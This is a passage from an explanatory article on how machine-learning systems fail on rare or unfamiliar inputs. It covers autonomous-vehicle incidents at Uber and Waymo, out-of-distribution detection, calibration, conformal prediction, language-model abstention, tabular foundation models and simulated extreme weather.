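The woman was walking across the road throughout this time, but each new classification erased the record of her sideways movement. When a classification stayed the same, the system predicted she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into its path for the plan to work.

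Avoiding the woman now required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. In such an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. It no longer could, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the Volvo hit her at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking without the delay, but within the system's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to 30–35 mph. The earlier prediction errors therefore mattered more than the delay.

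Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

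A person pushing a bicycle across a road at night may have been rare in Uber's training data, which could explain the unstable classifications. The NTSB does not describe those data, so this is a guess. The faulty rules are much better established. Uber later made the system keep an object's previous positions after reclassifying it and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact. But it also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show whether the new rules alone would have been enough.

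The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The investigators also blamed Uber's safety culture. The company had no safety division and rarely reviewed the video of its operators. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one, although people are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails. Uber also knew about the hazard of people crossing outside crosswalks. Its operators often encountered such pedestrians, and the company trained them for this but prepared its software less well.

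### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove past while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

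Waymo's vehicles had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After Waymo changed how its software predicted the intentions of other road users, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the taxi drove on. In November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus took precedence. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. According to Good Morning America, officials in Austin, Texas, where school bus cameras recorded the taxis, counted at least 19 cases of taxis passing school buses from August to early December.

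School buses were familiar to the system, and Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the new software. On this account, an old rule and a new prediction method interacted badly, and there is little reason to think more training examples of buses would have helped. Waymo also treated buses as part of its design domain. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that it kept operating in school districts, although Texas authorities had asked it to suspend service there.

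The explanation may be incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo finished installing the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The review is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted*, 2026).

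### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask Waymo for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The requests came faster than Waymo could answer them, and waiting vehicles added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some vehicles stopped at intersections and others in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

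A single dark traffic signal was within the design domain, and the vehicles had a rule for it, but thousands of dark signals at once was unusual. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A support team that can handle occasional, unrelated requests may fail when one event causes the whole fleet to send requests at once. Stopping to wait seems cautious for one vehicle, but it also made traffic worse when many did it.

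Waymo paused the service and sent its vehicles back to their depots in stages. It then began an update that gives vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. The main weakness was in supervision, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the vehicles failed to recognise the dark signals.

### Floods and closed freeway lanes

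On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The fault was in its response, since the sensors had found the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that could respond the same way.

The same day, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation to exclude more times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The vehicle had therefore been within its domain when it encountered the water, but the new scope excluded conditions of that kind. Whether an event counts as inside the domain can depend on the date of the specification, and narrowing the domain does not improve the vehicle's ability to handle a flood. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

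According to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, Waymo extended its domain in November 2025 by opening freeway rides to the public. In April 2026, its vehicles failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both.

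Of these cases, the failure to recognise construction zones is closest to data starvation. Temporary layouts of signs and cones vary, and some may have been rare in the training data. But the recall report does not describe the training data, and poor sensing or a badly designed rule could also make a vehicle miss a closure. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them, and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

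The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another vehicle tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department imposed the ban by changing Waymo's permit, so a regulator can also narrow a design domain (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

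Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. Its service had included freeways in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for a problem with closed lanes that still had no permanent remedy. The other was for vehicles not staying stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already corrected with an update.

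### Crash rates and failure rates

By December 2025, Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. Around that time, the company reported that they had 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. If these figures are right, rare situations have not cancelled out the vehicles' advantage in ordinary driving.

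Overall crash rates do not show how well automated vehicles handle rare situations. The incidents behind the recalls for school buses and closed lanes involved no known collisions, so they would not have raised the crash rate. Closed lanes also make up a small share of all driving, so a fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall but worse at handling closed lanes.

Investigations can't supply the missing failure rates. The rate for school buses would be the number of illegal passes divided by the number of encounters with stopped buses. Citations and bus cameras catch only some of the passes, and Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA's total is not public. Waymo's recall report doesn't give the number of encounters. For the power cut, Waymo published how many dark traffic signals its vehicles crossed, but not how often they got stuck.

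Uber's automated vehicles had one fatal crash in about 50,000 trips on the Tempe route, but these figures don't give a reliable fatal crash rate. Even if the trips were independent tests of the same system, the 95% confidence interval would run from one fatal crash in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million. Uber also changed its software over time, its operators could intervene, and the route attracted attention only because someone had died there.

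Investigations are most useful for explaining how a failure happened. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle, and none was a collision with a pedestrian, so these counts gave little warning of the fault. The second-by-second record of the Tempe crash alone showed that the system discarded the pedestrian's past movement whenever it changed its classification of her.

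## Tests of whether a model recognises unfamiliar input

To avoid a crash, a vehicle that meets something it cannot handle must recognise the problem in time to slow down or ask for help. A model may give no warning by itself. Nothing in the output of the cyclone models trained without strong storms showed that their forecasts were wrong. Researchers have therefore built separate detectors for unfamiliar input and methods for estimating how reliable a model's answers are.

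### How the main detectors work

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest use the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a number f for each class, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities. Its confidence is the largest of them:

confidence = max over k of exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_c)

With two classes and the numbers 2 and 0, the confidence is 88%. The detector flags inputs whose confidence is too low.

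A second method compares a new image's features with those of the training images. Features are the numbers that represent an image just before a network's final step. The developer averages the features of the training images in each class and measures the distance from the new image's features to the nearest average. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little.

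Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting parameters and see whether they disagree. If two networks each give an image a 50% chance of showing pneumonia, the image is probably ambiguous. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the training data evidently did not determine the answer.

Finally, a generative model can estimate the likelihood p(x) of an input under the training distribution, and the detector flags inputs with a low likelihood.

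### False alarms when unfamiliar input is rare

Developers often set a detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image classifiers this way. Detectors based on the classifiers' outputs missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

Suppose a hospital's detector misses exactly 60% of unfamiliar images, and 100 of the next 10,000 images are unfamiliar. The middle row of the table follows from these figures. The other rows assume that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width.

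| Familiar images flagged | Unfamiliar images found | Unfamiliar images missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 82 | 99 | 15% |
| 5% | 40 | 60 | 495 | 7% |
| 20% | 71 | 29 | 1,980 | 3% |

No threshold gives this detector both few misses and few false alarms, even though its AUC of 0.84 seems respectable. If half the images were unfamiliar, 89% of its alarms at the middle threshold would be correct. A test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images is therefore a poor guide to the workload in a hospital where unfamiliar images are rare.

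### High confidence far from the data

Confidence can also fail completely as a warning. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% far from the training data, because the gap between its two highest class scores keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence, 4 gives 98%, and 10 gives more than 99.99%. Dividing all the scores by a constant only increases the distance at which this happens.

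Real images have a limited range of brightness, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then brought the brightness back into the valid range. The networks were still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images.

They also trained networks to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a classifier of animals and vehicles wrongly accepted 12% of house numbers after this training, down from 78%. The share stayed at about 71% for photographs of other everyday objects and animals, which were more like the training images. Ordinary networks also missed more unfamiliar images when these resembled the training data. A classifier of handwritten digits missed only 0.3% of grey photographs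 but 37% of handwritten letters.

Adding an extra class to a ReLU classifier can prevent arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the extra class dominates the original ones there. The proof does not cover unfamiliar inputs close to the training data.

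### Calibration under shift

A model can remain useful on changed data if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens under 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five intensities. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A group of predictions with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 20 percentage points.

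The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error across the distorted versions of two image datasets, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ten networks averaged | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

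Temperature scaling divides the network's class scores by a constant chosen on held-out familiar data. It worked well for mild distortions, but the error grew with stronger ones. Averaging the predictions of several networks worked best on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help. On a dataset of online advertisements, however, the averaged predictions were no better calibrated than those of one network under the larger shifts.

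Even the best method, which averaged the predictions of several networks, could be badly overconfident about unknown classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on DNA from those classes and 60 others. When the averaged predictions had at least 90% confidence, they were right less than 65% of the time.

More recent results are better but follow the same broad pattern. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compares five training methods and ten corrections applied after training, under natural changes in the data. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several of them worked best overall. Methods designed for such changes did not necessarily beat simpler corrections, and better calibration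 on changed data often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

### When detection is learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses learning theory to study whether any detector can work in general. It calls detection learnable if some method, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest possible error as those data accumulate, whatever unfamiliar data later arrive from an allowed collection.

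Recognising unfamiliar inputs is provably impossible in general if they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose some children's X-rays look exactly like adults'. The best decision about such an image depends on how many children the hospital will see, which the model cannot learn from adult training data. The problem can remain even without overlap, because any finite set of training examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs might lie.

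Detection becomes learnable under stronger conditions, such as when there are only finitely many possible inputs and the network is large enough. When there are finitely many candidate training distributions over a bounded range of inputs, detection is learnable if and only if, for each candidate, a single detector can come close to the best possible performance on both the familiar data and every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it.

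Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic about unfamiliar inputs that lie far from familiar ones. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as the training examples cover more of the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and either has a sufficiently smooth distribution.

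These results fit the experiment with the digit classifier, which rejected photographs easily and letters poorly. They also explain why Fang, Li and colleagues advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUC, so choosing a better threshold would not by itself remove the difficulty.

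### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Detectors that use a distance rule usually measure distance using a classifier's features. Li and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because a classifier learns only what separates its known classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two largely overlapped. The distance detector had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

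Low confidence is a flawed test of unfamiliarity because it measures doubt about which known class is correct. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may have two correct labels, so a classifier can be unsure about it even if such photographs are common in training. When Li and colleagues compared familiar images that had several valid labels with images of new classes, confidence separated the two groups with an AUC of only about 0.6. Disagreement between networks is flawed for a related reason, since networks trained on enough familiar data can agree about the known classes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

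A model's likelihood measures how probable an input is under the familiar distribution, but not under the unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, though 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Detecting unfamiliar values by this likelihood gives an AUC of 0.86, while ranking the values from low to high gives 0.92. Modelling familiar data more accurately can therefore make detection worse.

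Training a model with an "anything else" class doesn't reliably teach it to recognise unfamiliar input unless the examples in that class resemble the input it will receive in use. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Larger pretrained models did better, but even the features of the largest one they tested didn't distinguish some unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

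A detector that scores well on one dataset may therefore score poorly on another. Detectors can still be useful, because unfamiliar input often has unusual features and leads to low-confidence predictions.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital adopting a model may care more about the model's accuracy across all its patients than about single images. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate that accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model classifies 93% of held-out images correctly, they find the confidence level that 93% of those images exceed. If only 80% of the new hospital's images exceed that level, they predict 80% accuracy there.

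*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that when networks' accuracies on familiar and changed data lie along a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree usually lie along nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on changed data from its accuracy on familiar data. Suppose the line fitted to agreement rates has a slope of 1 on the probit scale, and pairs that agree on 90% of familiar images agree on 78% of new ones. A network with 95% accuracy on familiar images should then have about 87% accuracy on the new ones.

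Neither method can work for every shift. If the second hospital changed how it labels its patients, accuracy would change, but the images, confidence and agreement would not. Networks that rely on the same misleading cue can also agree on a wrong answer.

Both methods need unlabelled images from deployment. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looked instead for warning signs in the training run. Small networks learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and every training image contained a coloured pixel that revealed the answer. In many runs, accuracy on images without the pixel at first kept pace with accuracy on images with it, but later fell behind.

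A simple classifier received summaries of the previous 100 training steps, including the network's loss, its confidence and the size of its parameter changes. It predicted whether a lasting accuracy gap of more than 5 points would begin within 200 steps. On new runs it was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a predictor that used only the number of steps. In runs that never developed a gap, it gave false warnings about 3% of the time.

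Its accuracy fell to 58% for another type of network, though a version using only confidence and related measures still reached 65%. Monin also knew the misleading cue in advance and used images without it to select the runs. The experiment shows that a warning can exist before the failure, but a developer who doesn't know which cue to worry about can't yet rely on it.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

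Conformal prediction (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, 2005) gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital wants a rate of 90% and has 99 labelled images that were not used in training. It gives each image a score, equal to 1 minus the model's probability for the correct diagnosis, and takes the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new patient, it scores each possible diagnosis in the same way, and the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

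If the new patient comes from the same distribution, the score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the cut-off at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, but a poor one produces sets of diagnoses too large to be useful.

The guarantee is an average over patients, so a rare disease could be missing from the prediction set of every patient who has it. The guarantee also depends on the distribution of patients staying the same. If a fifth of the patients at a new hospital are children and the adults are unchanged, the rate could fall to 72%, which would happen if the children's sets never contained the right diagnosis.

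*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift by giving the labelled cases importance weights, if those weights are known. The prediction set becomes uninformative when relevant cases are scarce. In the earlier example, where one kind of case made up 1% of training and 90% of deployment, a new case of that kind would carry about 8% of the total weight even with 1,000 labelled cases. If the hospital wanted a rate of 95%, the set would have to include every possible diagnosis, because 8% is more than the 5% error that rate allows.

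### Whether language models abstain

A detector of unusual input cannot flag a question to a language model such as "When was this person born?", because the question is ordinary text even if the answer was missing from the model's training text. The model has to recognise that it lacks the fact. Facts that training text mentions rarely or never are a common source of error.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully worded instruction in the prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

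Training can change this behaviour a great deal. In a post that accompanied the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The newer model's share of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower, while its share of correct answers was only 2 points lower. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

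It still gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it did not reliably abstain when it should have. Checking two answers for consistency had a similar effect on Gemini 3 Pro, but lost more correct answers. These results cover a few models and mostly short questions. They show that a model can get better at abstaining without gaining knowledge, but not how often current models abstain properly in long conversations or practical work.

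### Unusual input, wrong answers and when to stop

A model can still be right about an unusual input. The chest X-ray tool for adults ranked most children's images correctly, although it had trained on no children. Developers often want this, because a good classifier should give the same diagnosis when only the scanner changes. Li and colleagues point out that predictions this stable are a poor way to detect the change. Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images can also make it less accurate on altered images that it could otherwise have classified. In their experiment, this training lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

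A model can also be wrong on ordinary input, since a second hospital may define pneumonia differently. According to *OODBench*, research has moved from detecting new classes towards detecting failures, meaning inputs that the model misclassifies. Detecting failures is closer to what a hospital needs, but testing how well a detector does this requires correct labels from the hospital where the model is used.

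Even a reliable probability of error does not settle whether the system should stop. If an answer is wrong with probability p, a wrong answer costs C and stopping costs S, then stopping is better when

p × C > S

Suppose missing a disease is 50 times as harmful as referring a patient to a specialist. The system should then refer a patient once the chance of a miss exceeds 2%. If the nearest specialist is a day's journey away and a referral is five times as harmful as before, the limit rises to 10%, even though the model and the image are the same. The harm from stopping can also depend on how many systems stop at once, as it did for Waymo's vehicles in the San Francisco power cut.

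## Trials of remedies

Referring a difficult case to a person prevents a wrong answer, but someone still has to do the work. Other remedies give the model more examples of the target cases, add knowledge from outside its data, or narrow the task. To show that a remedy works, researchers have to compare it with a conventional method that was tuned as carefully and given the same target data, because almost any remedy can look good against a weak baseline.

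### Pretraining on synthetic tables

Hospitals and banks keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each patient or customer and a column for each feature. For years, the usual method for such data was gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. Developers have to fit and tune a new model for each table, and a table of 200 patients has little data for tuning.

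TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, does most of its learning before it receives the user's table. Its developers train one network on millions of artificial tables. To make a table, a program draws a random causal graph, calculates each variable from its causes with a random function and some noise, then uses some of the variables as columns and one as the label. The network receives some rows with their labels, D, and has to predict the label y of another row x. Training lowers the average of

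−log q(y | x, D)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the true label. For a real table, the user's labelled rows take the place of D, and the network predicts the other labels without changing its parameters.

The best prediction under this loss is an average over every process that could have produced the table, with each process weighted by its probability given the labelled rows. Suppose that in half the artificial tables 80% of people with a certain mutation are ill, and in the other half 20% are. A real table contains three people with the mutation, all ill. The first process is now 64 times as likely as the second, so the next person with the mutation has a 79% chance of being ill, rather than the 100% that counting the three cases would give.

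This works only to the extent that the real table resembles the artificial ones, as the company Neuralk-AI notes in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on its own models of this type. The company tested ten such models on a table in which the label depended on whether an odd number of eight yes-or-no features were "yes". The table had about six training rows for each of the 256 combinations. Three models, two of them Neuralk-AI's own, reached the best possible accuracy of 95.4%, but six scored between 51% and 67%.

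The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 features. Prior Labs, which develops the model, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the current version can handle a million rows and 6,000 features. On TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, the strongest variant won 96% of its comparisons with the best conventional model. Competition among these models is close, and by mid-November 2026 two rivals, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, led TabArena's classification ranking.

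### Where conventional methods still win on tables

TabArena contains mostly small and medium-sized tables, with test rows drawn at random from the same source as the training rows. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models with eight conventional methods on 142 more varied datasets. The pretrained models were clearly better on half of the datasets, and at least one equalled the best conventional method on another 20%. They ranked significantly worse only when a dataset had more than 100,000 training rows or tested them on groups absent from training, such as a new hospital.

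In one test, TabPFN-3 fell far behind boosted trees and conventional neural networks on the 22 largest datasets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* reports that the model beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows and 200 features. The two tests used different data, but the unfavourable result deserves more weight because some of the researchers who reported it helped develop TabPFN-3.

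*TabPFN-3.5* reports a much smaller gap, though tuned combinations of conventional neural networks still lead on large tables, new groups and later time periods. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, the new version equals the best conventional methods on new groups and later periods. However, for some of the datasets with new groups, Prior Labs gave the model each row's group, which the benchmark normally removes, and this may explain some of the improvement.

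Pretraining on synthetic tables does not remove the effect of distribution shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three datasets. In one, the models predicted high blood lead levels in children whose households were at a different poverty level from those in the training data. AUC fell after the shift in all three datasets, by between 0.003 and 0.060. The study did not include boosted trees, so it doesn't show whether their AUC would have fallen more.

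### Priors from language models

TabPFN's artificial tables lack information about what real columns mean, such as the fact that smoking raises the risk of cancer. Language models can learn such facts from their training text. *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) used this knowledge to improve regression models, which give each feature a coefficient for the size and direction of its effect. A Bayesian prior specifies which coefficient values are plausible before the model is fitted to data.

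The LoID method gives a language model an unfinished sentence about the effect of a feature, such as education, on the outcome, such as income. It then compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If "positive" is three times as likely as "negative", the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. LoID repeats this with ten different wordings. The average score sets the centre of the prior, and the standard deviation of the scores sets its width. When the wordings disagree, the prior is wider and the data can override it more easily.

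Rezaeimanesh and colleagues removed certain groups or ranges from the training data of 15 datasets and tested the models on the full population. The table shows six of them. The plain prior assumes only that coefficients are probably near zero, so it is the fair baseline for measuring what the language model adds.

| Dataset | Measure | Incomplete data, no prior | Incomplete data, plain prior | Incomplete data, LoID | Full data, no prior |
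|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | AUC | 0.414 | 0.510 | 0.745 | 0.809 |
| Head and neck cancer | AUC | 0.542 | 0.567 | 0.696 | 0.998 |
| Kidney disease | AUC | 0.822 | 0.715 | 0.901 | 0.993 |
| Bank marketing | AUC | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.652 | 0.878 |
| Concrete strength | Squared error | 469 | 166 | 121 | 98 |
| Power plant output | Squared error | 515 | 24 | 510 | 21 |

LoID beat the plain prior on all of the 15 datasets except bank marketing, bike hire and the power plant. For the power plant, the language model correctly predicted the direction of effects such as that of temperature, but not their size at that plant. The plain prior had already recovered almost all of the lost performance, and LoID undid that recovery. For bank marketing, the language model had little basis for judging features such as the number of days since the bank last contacted a customer.

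LoID recovered a reported average of 42% of the performance lost through the missing data. This average uses zero for the two datasets on which LoID did worse than no prior. If they count as losses, the average is about 34%, compared with about 11% for the plain prior. The result for head and neck cancer is especially useful because that dataset was unpublished, so it can't have been in the language model's training text. The other 14 datasets are public, and the training text may have included analyses of them.

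The method is also fragile. On a dataset about strokes, raising the number of wordings from 10 to 15 lowered the AUC from 0.69 to 0.39. On 13 of the 15 datasets, the method still did better than asking a language model for the predictions directly. The 2026 review *The Illusion of Replacement* finds that boosted trees overtake direct prediction as labelled data accumulate, and that they use much less computation.

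### Learning more from limited text

Developers of language models can also run short of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to about four times was nearly as good as training on an equal amount of new text. Further repetition helped less and less, until extra computation brought almost no benefit.

Later work made repeated training on the same text more useful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens, the short units into which software splits text. With the usual settings, larger models and more repetition eventually led to overfitting. Raising weight decay, which keeps parameters small, to about 30 times its usual strength prevented this. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. They estimated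 that the full combination could match their baseline's loss with about a fifth as much text. A single model trained to imitate the group kept 83% of the benefit of averaging at an eighth of the size.

Another approach changes what the model has to predict. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden words, so the words it must predict change each time it sees the same sentence. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that such models benefit from many more repetitions of the data than ordinary autoregressive models, and overtake them when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

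These methods help a model learn general patterns from less text, but they can't supply an isolated fact, such as a birthday, that the text doesn't contain.

### Simulated and altered storms

For a storm stronger than any on record, there are no examples to repeat in training, so researchers have to generate them. Kieu, Luong and Nguyen (2025) did this with a physics-based weather model in *NWP-Based Deep Learning for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Prediction*. The grid of ERA5, the usual training data, is too coarse to show the core of an intense cyclone, so they simulated cyclones on a 2 km grid and trained a network to estimate intensity from the results. They conclude that networks estimate intensity better when the data include small-scale processes.

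The dataset has 14,400 snapshots but only ten simulated storms, each lasting ten days. All ten began with the same conditions over a sea of constant temperature, though the researchers varied how the model represented processes such as cloud formation. They also tested the network on a simulated storm. The study provides useful evidence about the value of fine detail, but ten idealised storms cover little of the variety of real ones.

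Hurricane Fiona moved north towards Canada in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have sent it west towards the United States, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Their weather model, NeuralGCM, is differentiable, so a program can calculate how each change to the starting conditions affects the forecast. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated storm turned towards the coast and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy.

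An emergency planner could use the altered storm as a worst case, but not to decide how often to expect one. None of 1,000 forecasts from random changes of similar size came close to it. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and Hakim and Agrawal do not know how much this affected the result.

### Estimating the odds of rare events

To estimate how likely an extreme event is, a simulation has to produce it at the correct frequency. A heatwave that occurs once in 10,000 years will probably not appear in 400 simulated summers. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, therefore directed their simulations towards heatwaves and corrected the probabilities to account for this.

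In one trial, researchers ran 400 simulations at a time with PlaSim, a simplified climate model. At set intervals, an AI model trained on 100 years of PlaSim data forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave. The method copied those simulations and ended some of the others. It also adjusted each simulation's weight so that the copies did not make heatwaves seem more common than they were.

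Lancelin and colleagues compared their method's results with those of 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations. The method gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only for heatwaves up to about one in 50 years. An older version of the method, which copied the simulations that were already hot, wrongly suggested that heatwaves have an upper limit.

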